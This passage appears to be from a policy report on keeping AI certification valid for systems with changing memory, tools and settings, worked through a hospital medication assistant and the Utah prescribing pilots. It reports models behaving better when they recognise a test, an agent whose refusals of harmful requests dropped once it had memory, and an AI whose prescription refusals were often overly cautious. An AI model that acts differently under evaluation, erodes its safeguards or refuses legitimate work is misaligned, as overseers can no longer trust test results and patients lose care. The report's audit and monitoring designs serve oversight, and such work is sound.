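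Dynamic tool discovery also conflicts with the Act's requirement for written agreements with tool suppliers, because a provider cannot sign an agreement with a supplier its agent has not yet found. The provider can avoid the problem by limiting the agent to an approved list of tools, which seems a minor restriction for a medication assistant.

The orchestration gap can affect a hospital even if none of its systems is an agent. Schnurr describes a surgical department with four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its score influences how cautiously another system suggests anaesthetic doses and how readily a third raises an alarm on the ward, and the alarm system informs decisions about beds. The risk score's provider recalibrates it on newer data, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. The alarm system may now perform worse,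 because its provider validated it on the old scores. No single product has undergone a substantial modification, but the combination has changed. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which gives the alarm system's provider a reason to look for the problem but doesn't make anyone responsible for the combination.

### Is it still the same system?

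Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act depends on an unstated theory of when a changed thing remains the same thing. Ferrario proposes an explicit theory, under which an AI system stays the same system if it keeps its function, its requirements for working properly, and its level of performance against those requirements.

Ferrario's example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the company retrains it every night for about a month and adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the company insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Unless the company had set out the changes in advance, Ferrario agrees with the clinicians, because the new rules and explanations changed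 what counts as working properly.

This is useful because it shows that stable accuracy isn't enough to establish that a system is still the same one. As a legal test, however, the definition is too strict. Taken literally, it makes an assistant a different system when its failure rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, although no regulator would want to discourage that change. Ferrario also combines the requirements into one overall score, so clearer explanations could offset more frequent dosing errors, leaving the score unchanged while patients became less safe.

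The theory is more helpful on when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system, a question that Ferrario says the Act leaves open for stand-alone systems. In the earlier example, the assistant fails 0.5% of the time on wards with sound memories and 6% on wards with harmful ones. By Ferrario's test these are different systems, although they share a certificate. Certifying each ward separately would be impractical, but the test correctly implies that a good result on the children's ward does not show that the assistant is safe on the kidney ward. Ferrario presents the theory as an aid to audits and disputes, not as a validated procedure. It could help decide whether a fault found at one hospital requires action at the others.

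### Permitted changes that users cannot follow

A change can be lawful and still mislead the people who use the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which users can't tell why a system now gives a different answer to the same question. Doctors learn from experience when to trust a system, but that experience may no longer apply after an update, even if the new version is better and needs no new assessment.

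If the provider announced every change, users would soon stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds instead. The provider would track the system's performance on each requirement and inform users only when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on it. Different groups would receive different information, so a doctor might get one sentence and an auditor the full record.

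The assistant has an advantage over retrained models because its notes are ordinary text, so it could show which ones it had consulted for an answer. A doctor who saw "round doses down" beside a recommendation would have a fair chance of spotting the problem. Without that feature, the doctor would have to search all the notes, of which there would be about 1,800 after six months on a typical ward.

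Thresholds work less well for rare cases. Suppose one question in 200 on the kidney ward concerns a patient with healthy kidneys, and the rounding note makes the assistant answer every such question wrongly. The ward's failure rate rises by at most half a percentage point. If the provider informs staff only about changes of a full point, they will not hear about an error that affects every such patient. The provider would need separate thresholds for different kinds of patient and would have to know in advance which kinds matter. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their proposal with a medical example but do not test it with users, so it is also unknown whether busy staff would act on the notices.

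They focus on changes over time, not differences between copies of a system. A hospital would face both. A doctor who works on the children's ward in the morning and the kidney ward in the afternoon could ask the assistant the same question on both wards and get two different doses. The doctor would receive no notice of a change, because the assistant's memory had not changed on either ward that day.

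## Which events should force a new evaluation?

Neither the FDA's questions nor the EU rule on substantial modification specifies when to test the ward memories again. A re-evaluation trigger is a defined event, date or measurement that requires someone to run a new test. The developers of the most advanced AI models have written such triggers into their safety policies. Most of these triggers depend on a model becoming more capable, so very few would apply if an assistant's own notes made it worse.

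### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who can observe it | What it misses | How often it fires needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete change (new model, prompt or tool) | Whoever makes the change | Growing memory, and changes inside an outside tool | Often, because most releases are harmless |
| Amount of change (training compute, number of notes) | The model's developer, or the memory software | Small changes with large effects | Sometimes, when harmless material accumulates |
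| Elapsed time | Anyone | Whatever happens between the dates | Often, if little has changed |
| Measured performance | Whoever can judge the answers | Rare failures, and errors that the judge also makes | At a rate the tester can choose |
| Incident | Staff and patients | Harm that nobody notices or traces to the system | Seldom, but it comes too late for the first patient |
| Change of use | The deployer, or anyone who reads the questions | Gradual drift that nobody declares | Seldom |

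Only the elapsed-time trigger works without anyone noticing anything, which makes it useful for the ward memory.

The harm done by a needless trigger depends on what the trigger sets off. In the medication assistant's case, the ward pharmacist could take over. deVadoss shows that switching to a fallback reduces the total loss only if its cost per task is smaller than the resulting drop in the failure rate, counting one failure as one unit of loss. If the assistant's failure rate has risen to 1.6% and the pharmacist's is 0.5%, switching is worthwhile if one unsafe answer does more harm than about 91 pharmacist answers cost, which is plausible for dosing errors. But if the assistant's failure rate is still 0.5%, switching gains nothing. Most triggers should therefore start a test while the assistant keeps running, and only a few should suspend it.

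### What AI developers have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The policies do not cover dosing errors, but they could apply to the model inside the assistant.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It must do an extra analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do one, within 30 days, if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models. These rules do not mention memory or tools, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that some misbehaviour may depend on context and be harder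 to find than expected.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a broader list, which covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards reports don't address. Examples include new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and small updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features", if they make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable".

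OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company still applied the framework on 1 September, when further evaluations led it to place its Astra model in the highest category of cybersecurity capability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases. After later rounds of training, the company checks whether the model's capabilities have changed materially. It repeats the full assessment if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and this could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The framework calls such a change a "substantial modification". The EU AI Act uses the same term, but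 its test concerns compliance and intended purpose rather than capability.

Earlier policies relied more on numerical thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. *Version 2.0* replaced these figures with "regularly" and added evaluations of models that might show an exceptional increase in capability.

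Anthropic's threshold for a new evaluation was a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, replaced this threshold with scheduled reports and the "significantly more capable" test. A developer can measure compute before it runs any test, but it could interpret "significantly" to suit itself. However, the newer wording also covers gains that take little computing power.

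### Rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with them. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies the Code, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. The framework's examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that increase risk, and serious incidents. The Code's examples also include access to additional tools.

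Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It doesn't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. If accumulated memory made a system less reliable but no more capable, the review could therefore end without an update.

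As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Ward notes involve no training, so no number of them could reach this threshold.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The table shows how these policies and rules would probably treat tools and memory.

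| Policy or rule | Does a new tool count? | Does a growing memory count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Not by itself | Not by itself, though the regular reports continue |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, if it makes the earlier reports inapplicable | Adding a memory feature might, but its later growth probably would not |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not without a new version of the model | No |
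| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it changes the model's abilities or risks materially | Only if someone finds that it materially increases the risk |
| Commission guidelines on modifiers | No | No |
| SB 53 | Only if the result is a substantially modified model | Probably not |

The developers have a good reason to concentrate on the model. OpenAI tests it with the best available scaffolds, at the highest settings, and in a version that rarely refuses, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. If a test found that maximum, a tool added later could not exceed it. But OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving.

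An estimate of a model's maximum capability also doesn't show how often a ward assistant with 1,800 notes will get a dose wrong. The coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests once it had a memory still had the same weights, so a trigger based on new models would not have led anyone to test it again.

### The fingerprint dilemma

deVadoss proposes a much stricter rule, under which any change in the configuration's digital fingerprint voids the claim. Software computes this short code from the whole configuration, and changing one character produces an unrelated code. A comparison therefore shows that something has changed, but not how much. deVadoss suggests that this could give "substantial modification" a precise meaning, because every change to the configuration would count as one. The platform that hosts the system would run the check, so that the deployer could not conceal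 a change.

The rule works well for anything people release deliberately. It requires needless tests, for example after someone corrects a typo in the prompt, but it is hard to evade. It is harder to apply to memory, which deVadoss includes in the configuration, because the word could mean either the notes themselves or the software that manages them.

If the fingerprint covers the notes, the claim fails almost immediately. Together, the 20 wards run 500 tasks and save 200 notes a day, so the fingerprint changes every two and a half tasks on average. Repeating the 2,000-task test after each note would take 400,000 test tasks a day, or 800 for every real one.

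Repeated certification also gives a bad system more chances to pass. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of withdrawal and re-certification, with 400 test cases in each. In the hardest scenario, about 30% of the versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit and should not have passed, while the rest had rates well below it. The results depended on the risk of wrong approval allowed in each round.

| Allowed risk of a wrong approval | Good versions that passed | Simulations with at least one wrong approval |
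|---|---|---|
| Halved each round | 21% | 1% |
| The same each round | 94% | 23% |
| Spent on each test and partly earned back by approvals | 92% | 34% |

The last method, α-investing, limits the share of approvals that are wrong rather than the chance that any are. According to deVadoss, this share is arguably what a regulator cares about. For a hospital that uses only one system, the chance of a wrong approval seems at least as important.

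The halving method would soon exclude the assistant. If its true failure rate were 0.5%, it would pass the first 2,000-task test about 70% of the time and the fifth about 22% of the time. The assistant writes one new note every two and a half tasks, so the fifth test would be due around the thirteenth task of its first day.

Certifying each ward separately would not solve the problem, because each ward also saves a note every two and a half tasks. If each of the 20 tests had a 5% chance of approving a ward whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one wrong approval could reach 64%. deVadoss warns that a firm could split one deployment into many to get a new allowance for each, and proposes a single allowance for the whole firm.

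If the fingerprint covers only the memory software, it stays the same no matter how many notes the assistant saves or how high its failure rate climbs. Depending on what the fingerprint covers, the strict rule would therefore either void the claim almost constantly or miss the change that matters most.

### Three compromises

One compromise is to fingerprint the memory rules, which set what the assistant may save, how long it keeps each note, and how it searches its notes. These rules change only when the provider releases an update, so the fingerprint stays stable between releases. It would also have caught the new version in the earlier example, which saved staff suggestions more readily. The memory experiments support this approach, since violations rose with some memory designs and stayed flat with another.

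However, the same rules can produce both good and bad memories. In the earlier example, the ward memories gradually pick up harmful notes and the failure rate passes 1%, even though the rules never change. Fingerprinting the rules is worthwhile, but a changed fingerprint cannot be the only trigger for a new evaluation.

Another compromise is to limit how far the memory may move from the states the provider tested. The earlier bound on the difference between two failure rates shows how strict this limit would have to be. The original test supported an upper bound of 0.85% on the failure rate, which is 0.15 percentage points below the threshold. If untested memories could raise the failure rate by 5.5 points, at most 2.7% of sessions could use them. One ward accounts for 5% of sessions, so a single ward using untested memories would exceed the limit. If the provider knew nothing about how the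 assistant behaves with untested memories, the limit would be about 0.15% of sessions, or less than one a day.

The provider could widen the tested range by running the first test with realistic memories of up to, say, 300 notes per ward. But the number of notes is only a rough measure of how far the system has moved from its tested state, since one note about rounding can change a dose while a hundred about units may do no harm. A limit on size would probably not have caught the simulated customer-service agent's collapse, which followed a single rewarded refund. The count is still easy to track and can be used to trigger a test, provided nobody treats a low count as evidence of safety.

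The remaining compromise is to re-test a sample of state snapshots, saved copies of the memory, tools and settings. Suppose the hospital copies all 20 ward memories once a month and runs 100 test tasks on each. It could apply the original pass mark of at most 12 failures in 2,000 tasks. As with the nightly tests in the draft change control plan, an assistant that fails only 0.5% of tasks would exceed that limit about one month in five.

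A separate rule for each ward works better. In 100 tasks, we would expect an average of 0.5 failures in a ward without harmful notes and six in a ward with them. If four or more failures trigger an alarm, the test detects a harmful ward memory about 86% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the hospital is only about 3% a month. The detection rate depends on the assumed 6% failure rate, and a memory that raised the rate to only 2% would usually go undetected.

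Of these compromises, only snapshots directly address the contents of the memory. A sensible set of triggers would therefore combine a fingerprint of everything people release, including the memory rules, with regular tests of memory snapshots.

### Triggers for the medication assistant

When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons "may no longer hold". The assistant's provider could do the same by writing down that its test assumed creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, adult patients and at most 300 notes per ward. A change that breaks any of these assumptions could then trigger a new evaluation.

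| Event | Who reports it | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider or the model's host | Full test before release, with empty and copied memories | A new model may use the same notes differently |
| Change to the prompt, settings, tools or memory rules | The provider or hospital IT staff | Full test if it affects doses, permissions or what the memory saves; otherwise a short test | The fingerprint catches the change but not its importance |
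| New laboratory unit or method | The laboratory | Test of the affected questions before the switch | The fingerprint stays the same |
| New guideline edition | The hospital pharmacy | Test of questions about the changed passages | The correct answers may have changed |
| 300 new notes on a ward, or a month since its last test | The memory software | 100 tasks on a copy of the ward's memory | Nobody decides on this change |
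| New note that could affect a dose | The memory software | Ten questions about patients it could harm, before the assistant uses it | Random tests seldom include these patients |
| Four failures in a ward test | Whoever runs the test | Return to the last memory that passed | The ward's memory is probably harmful |
| Serious incident | Hospital staff | Save a copy, switch off the ward's memory and search the others | Other wards may have similar notes |
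| New use or patient group | Hospital management, or a reviewer of sampled questions | No such use until someone has assessed it | Good dosing results are not evidence about triage |

The kidney-ward nurse's note about rounding doses down shows why the memory needs more than a monthly test. If one question in 200 on that ward concerns a patient with healthy kidneys, 100 random tasks will include no such patient about 61% of the time. One or two such patients would still produce too few failures to reach the alarm level of four. The ten targeted questions would probably catch the error, but only if whoever writes them thinks to include a patient with healthy kidneys. A note asking for shorter answers may lead the assistant to leave out a warning, and this check could miss the problem entirely because the note doesn't mention doses.

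The laboratory trigger depends on the laboratory reporting its changes. Staff can report a change of unit for creatinine in advance, so a written agreement should cover it. Introducing a new assay that reads 10% high is easier to overlook, because the laboratory may consider the change routine.

Nurses who start asking the system which patient to treat first are unlikely to report a change of use, so a reviewer could read 200 randomly chosen questions each month. If 1% of the month's 15,000 questions concerned triage, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one. The reading would take a few hours at most, and it could catch the change before management had made any decision about it.

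Monthly ward tests would need 24,000 test tasks a year, compared with 180,000 real ones, and would cause a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A harmful ward memory would stay in use for about 20 days on average, including the months when the test misses it. At 25 tasks a day, the ward would give about 28 more unsafe answers than a sound ward would. Weekly tests would cut these extra unsafe answers to about six, but would need 104,000 test tasks and cause nearly two false alarms a year.

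## Can monitoring keep a certificate valid between evaluations?

Even with weekly tests, a harmful note can affect patients for days before the next test. Monitoring can shorten that time because people judge the answers the medication assistant gives in ordinary use. The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale also depends on monitoring. If people judge enough answers, they can detect a large rise in the overall failure rate within days. A small rise, a problem on one ward or a rare harm takes much longer to detect.

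### From a requirement to a certificate's status

ETSI (2026), one of the EU's three official standards organisations, has published a method called continuous auditing-based conformity assessment (CABCA). ETSI intends it to support the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system goes on sale. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a cycle that repeats for as long as the system is in use:

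1. The provider gathers the requirements that apply to the system, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
2. It turns each requirement into risks, measurements and thresholds that software can read. For the assistant, "accurate advice" could become "fewer than 1% of answers are unsafe".
3. A date or an event, such as a model update or a sign of drift, starts an assessment.
4. Software collects evidence, including logs, test results, model parameters and samples of data.
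5. The software compares the evidence with the thresholds and links each finding to a requirement.
6. The provider or an outside auditor updates the system's conformity status.
7. If something is wrong, a named person is responsible for the correction, and the next cycle measures whether it worked.

Outside auditors can read the evidence through a secure connection, and a certification body can base its certificate on current data instead of last year's inspection.

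The provider carries out the second step, which matters most. If it measured only response times and software errors, the assistant's status could stay good while its dosing advice got worse. The triggers that Help Net Security lists concern models, data and performance, so the provider would also have to add one for growth in the ward notes. Neither ETSI's announcement nor Help Net Security's description reports trial results. CABCA is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

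### Why repeating the same test fails

The simplest way to update the status would be to repeat the original test every month. Suppose the assistant has lost its certificate because its failure rate is exactly 1%, and the provider applies again each month without improving it. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the assistant and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass in 24 months is

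$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 71\%$$

The corresponding figure in the 24-round simulation by deVadoss was only 23%, mainly because most of the versions there were well below the limit.

Even a good system would also fail some monthly tests. An assistant that fails only 0.5% of tasks still fails about one test in five, so it would lose its certificate at least once in most years.

### A score that stays valid at every look

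A sequential test avoids this problem because it allows someone to check the evidence after every answer. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. The score compares two explanations of the results so far: a failure rate of 1%, which is the limit, and a failure rate of 3%, which would clearly be too high. An unsafe answer is three times as likely under the second explanation, so it multiplies the score by 3. A safe answer is slightly less likely, so it multiplies the score by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. After $n$ answers with $k$ failures, the score is

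$$E_n=3^{k}\left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}$$

If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is $0.01\times 3+0.99\times\frac{0.97}{0.99}=1$, so the score does not grow on average. Such a score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. An alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole period, rather than 5% at each look.

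If the true rate is 3%, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.0132 per answer on average. The score reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches about 3.0, which takes roughly 230 answers, or slightly more because the last failure usually carries the score past 20. At 500 tasks a day, the assistant would trigger an alarm within about half a day.

The same score would probably miss the assistant's earlier rise to 1.6%. It shrinks on average whenever the true rate is below about 1.8%, and at 1.6% it has less than a 50% chance of ever reaching 20. The provider could instead design the score to detect a rate of 1.6%, so that each failure multiplies it by 1.6. This score would take about 1,950 answers to detect that rate, and it would still detect 3% in about 365.

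A long period of good results also delays detection. While the assistant fails only 0.5% of the time, the score keeps falling, and a later rise in the failure rate has to reverse that whole decline before it can trigger an alarm. After a good month, the score built around 3% would need about 17,000 answers, or more than a month, to detect a 3% failure rate.

One solution is to start a new score every day and keep the old ones running. With 360 scores over a year, each gets only a small share of the 5% allowance, so the alarm level rises from 20 to 7,200. The table shows roughly how many judged answers each design needs after a change. The first two columns of results assume the score is new when the change happens.

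| Failure rate after the change | Built for 3%, alarm at 20 | Built for 1.6%, alarm at 20 | Built for 1.6%, new score each day, alarm at 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 230 | 365 | 1,080 |
| 1.6% | Probably no alarm | 1,950 | 5,770 |

deVadoss simulated a monitor of this general type, with a 5% limit and a system that failed 2% of the time for its first 1,000 tasks. When the rate then jumped to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, after 55 more tasks on average. When it rose only to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in just 45% of the runs during the remaining 1,000 tasks. The runs that did detect the rise took 490 tasks on average.

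All these figures assume that somebody judges every answer immediately. If the hospital's pharmacists judged 50 randomly chosen answers a day, the monitor with daily scores would take about 115 days to detect the rise to 1.6%. In that time, the assistant would give more than 600 unsafe answers beyond those expected at 0.5%.

### Error budgets for getting the certificate back

After an alarm, the provider will want to correct the assistant and have it certified again. The choice of error budget for these repeated attempts determines who bears the risk.

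Halving the allowed risk each time protects patients best, because the risks of all the attempts together never exceed 5%, even if the results are not independent. But by the 25th attempt, the assistant could not regain its certificate even with a perfect result. A system exactly at the 1% limit has about a 1-in-500-million chance of answering 2,000 tasks without a failure, and the allowed risk would by then be even smaller than that.

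The alternative that deVadoss compares, α-investing, gives the provider a budget of allowed risk that starts at about 5%. The provider decides how much of it to allocate to each test. Passing a test adds up to 5% to the budget, and failing one removes slightly more than the amount allocated. A provider with a good record can therefore keep taking tests for years.

This reward makes sense if past success predicts future success, but a growing memory weakens that connection. After ten passes in a row, the account could hold about 55%, and the rules would allow a test with a 35% chance of approving a system exactly at the limit. The assistant would face its easiest test when it had the most notes. A regulator that used α-investing for such systems should cap that chance for every test.

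### Audits hidden in real traffic

A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. deVadoss cites earlier research in which language models acted differently when they inferred that they were being evaluated. On a hospital ward, a system could recognise a test because the invented patient has no laboratory history.

To prevent this, deVadoss proposes sealed audits, which judge the system on its ordinary work. Before the month begins, the auditor secretly picks, say, 1,500 of the next 15,000 tasks at random and publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the list without revealing it. The assistant answers all 15,000 tasks as usual, with no information about which answers will be judged. Afterwards, independent experts judge the chosen answers, and the auditor publishes the list so that anyone can check it against the code and confirm that the auditor did not swap a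 bad case for a good one.

In deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 6% of real tasks, but its certificate requires a failure rate below 5%. The system fails 2.4% of the test cases it recognises. If it recognises every test case, it has a 74% chance of wrongly passing an ordinary 400-case audit. That chance falls to 9% if it recognises half of them, and to 0.2% in a sealed audit.

Sealed audits are especially useful for systems with mutable state, because the sample includes ward memories in proportion to how much staff use them. But the result describes only the month that has just ended.

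The method also depends on conditions that a hospital might struggle to meet. The people who judge the answers must be independent of the provider, and the assistant must not be able to observe their work during the audit. A pharmacist who finds a dangerous dose on the third day of the month will want to correct it immediately. If the correction goes into the ward notes, the audit has changed the system it is measuring. Patient safety comes first, so the auditor would have to record the correction and treat the ward's later answers separately.

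Real traffic can also show whether the provider described the mix of tasks honestly. deVadoss simulated providers that could exaggerate the share of easy tasks. Providers whose systems should have failed still had a 46% chance of getting a certificate, but a heavy financial penalty for inaccurate descriptions reduced that chance to about 1%. For the assistant, the description would have to include the kinds of ward memory in use, which an auditor could check only with access to the notes.

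### When nobody knows the right answer

Every method so far needs someone to judge whether an answer was unsafe. Brecker and colleagues concluded from their interviews that changing AI systems need continuous assessment, but that this is possible only to a limited extent. They found that assessors struggle to tell desired changes from undesired ones. For example, if the assistant begins to recommend lower doses, it may have learned a bad habit from a nurse or correctly adapted to frailer patients.

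Evidence of an error can also come late. Brecker and colleagues describe how the property company Zillow used an algorithm to value houses that it bought. The market changed, the algorithm overestimated prices, and the company noticed too late, losing $304 million and closing the house-buying business in November 2021. A buyer learns what a house is worth only when it resells it. Similarly, a patient whose dose of blood thinner is too low may have a clot weeks later. If an error takes 30 days to show, the assistant will have answered another 15,000 questions before the monitor has any evidence of it.

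Expert review is faster, but reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose pharmacists notice 90% of the unsafe answers and wrongly label 1% of the safe ones as unsafe. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would appear to fail 1.4% of the time, and the monitor would eventually raise an alarm for a system that is within its limit. The provider could have a second pharmacist check every answer the first one rejects, but it would also need to check some of the accepted answers to estimate how many unsafe ones the first reviewer missed. deVadoss's simulations leave out grading errors and delays.

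Most monitoring covers too few tasks to rule out rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant causes serious harm in fewer than one task in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 consecutive tasks without such harm. That would take 60 days of use, assuming staff recognise every case. To show a rate below one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 tasks, which is more than the 180,000-task horizon in the assistant's conformance claim.

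### Separate and private memories

A monitor for the whole hospital can miss a serious problem on one ward. If harmful notes raise the failure rate to 6% on one of 20 equally busy wards and the others stay at 0.5%, the overall rate is only 0.78%. That is still within the certificate's limit for the hospital, so it would not trigger an alarm.

The provider could score each ward separately, but that would create 20 times as many opportunities for a false alarm, and each ward produces only 25 answers a day. With the score built around 3% and a new one started each day, detecting the 6% rate would take about 250 judged answers. That is ten days if pharmacists judge every answer on the ward and more than three months if they judge one in ten. Monitoring cannot replace the monthly test of copied ward memories, because the test would usually find the problem sooner. An assistant with a separate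 memory for each doctor would be even harder to monitor, because each memory would influence only a few answers a day.

Privacy limits what the provider can learn from an alarm. The hospital can judge the answers itself and send the provider only the number judged and the number found unsafe on each ward. These counts are enough to calculate the scores but not to discover what went wrong. Sharing anonymised records helps only partly, because judging a dose requires the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and those details can sometimes identify a person on a small ward.

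To find the cause, the hospital needs a snapshot of the system's state when it gave the answer. The snapshot should contain the model version, the prompt, the settings, the ward's notes, the retrieved guideline passages and the tools' responses. The evidence that Help Net Security lists for CABCA does not explicitly include a copy of the memory, so the provider would have to add one. A copy made at the end of the month may no longer contain the harmful note, and by then the laboratory tool may return a newer result.

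Even a complete snapshot may not reproduce the failure on the first attempt, because the model's answers vary. If a note causes an unsafe answer 30% of the time, ten repetitions have about a 97% chance of producing at least one. The hospital can then remove half of the notes and repeat the test to find which half contains the cause. Among 1,800 notes, about 11 such steps would identify a single harmful one, though finding two notes that are dangerous only in combination would take more work.

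### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne, with human review that loosens as evidence accumulates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement or approval. It is therefore weaker than a certificate, but it raises the same question of how much evidence justifies less checking. The table shows the stages as the company described them, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

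| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None reported |

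To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If 100 patients are treated without a serious event, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 200, the chance of seeing no serious harm would be 61% in the first 100 patients and 8% in the first 500. If it harmed one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 500 would still be 61%. In stage 1, physicians can also stop a dangerous prescription before it causes harm, so the absence of harm is partly due to them.

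The agreement target is similarly imprecise. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be as low as about 90%. If they agree with 475 of 500, it could be as low as about 93%. These numbers are modest, but the company can fairly argue that acne treatment is low-risk and supported by decades of evidence. The pilot would be much too small for the medication assistant because its errors can kill.

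Stage 3 could detect a moderate decline, but only slowly. If disagreement doubled from 5% to 10%, a sequential test would need about 145 reviewed cases to detect the change. That would take about six weeks for a service that issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and reviews a tenth of them. The stages that ABC News reports also move only towards less review. A plan for a system with a changing memory should state which results would bring back the earlier checks.

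An older Utah pilot shows that whether an AI meets an agreement target can depend on how agreement is defined. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and the company's physicians judged its decisions for the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. When they disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two agreed with the AI. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% target only by the second measure.

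The second review could only raise the figure, because nobody re-reviewed the renewals that the first physician accepted. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy takes a better approach. It expects companies to report how often physicians disagree with the AI and compare that with how often physicians disagree with each other. If two physicians disagree on 8% of cases, 9% disagreement with the AI is little cause for concern. But a measure this noisy could not show whether the medication assistant's failure rate is above or below 1%.

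Doctronic's pilot counts cases separately for each group of medicines. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 requests in a group before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they are sent. Separate counts prevent good results for asthma drugs from being counted as evidence about diabetes drugs, but they take time. The service received 2,317 requests between January and September, so a group that received a tenth of those requests would need almost ten months to reach 250.

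The company may also change the system during that time. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Such a change may well be an improvement, but the cases reviewed before it are evidence about a more cautious system. Unless the count restarts after the change, a group of medicines could reach 250 reviewed requests when physicians had checked only a few handled by the version that will later work without their review.

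## Can a system be built so that its state stays within what was certified?

Tests and monitoring find a harmful ward memory only after it has formed. A provider can also build the system so that harmful memories are less likely to form, or do less damage if they do. The table lists five ways to do this for the medication assistant, starting with the one that allows the least adaptation.

| Design | What the certificate covers | What can still change | How it fails |
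|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between conversations | The system with no notes | The conversation, the guidelines and outside tools | Those changes alter the answers anyway |
| Regular reset | Every memory that is likely to form before the next reset | The notes, for a limited time | Harmful notes form faster than expected |
| Versioned memory with rollback | Each released version | The draft of the next version | Reviewers miss a fault, or the old version no longer suits the hospital |
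| A gate that tests each change | The test and its pass marks | Anything that passes | The test misses a kind of harm, or small losses add up |
| A fixed safety layer | Limits on what the system may do | The whole memory | The system does harm within the limits |

### Removing or resetting the memory

If the assistant keeps no notes, testing it with empty memories tests the system that staff use. The kidney-ward nurse's remark about rounding doses down disappears when the conversation ends. Long conversations, new guidelines and a change of units at the laboratory can still affect the answers. The children's ward would also have to ask for milligrams per kilogram every time. Its staff might well keep a file of standing requests and paste it into each conversation, which would recreate the memory where the provider cannot see it.

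A regular reset lets the system have a memory but limits its age. In the earlier example, where 2% of sound ward memories pick up a harmful note each week, the failure rate rises towards 1.6% without resets. If the software deletes all notes every four weeks, the rate climbs from 0.5% to about 0.88% before each reset and averages about 0.7%. The provider could test memories up to four weeks old and reasonably claim that the assistant's failure rate stays below 1%.

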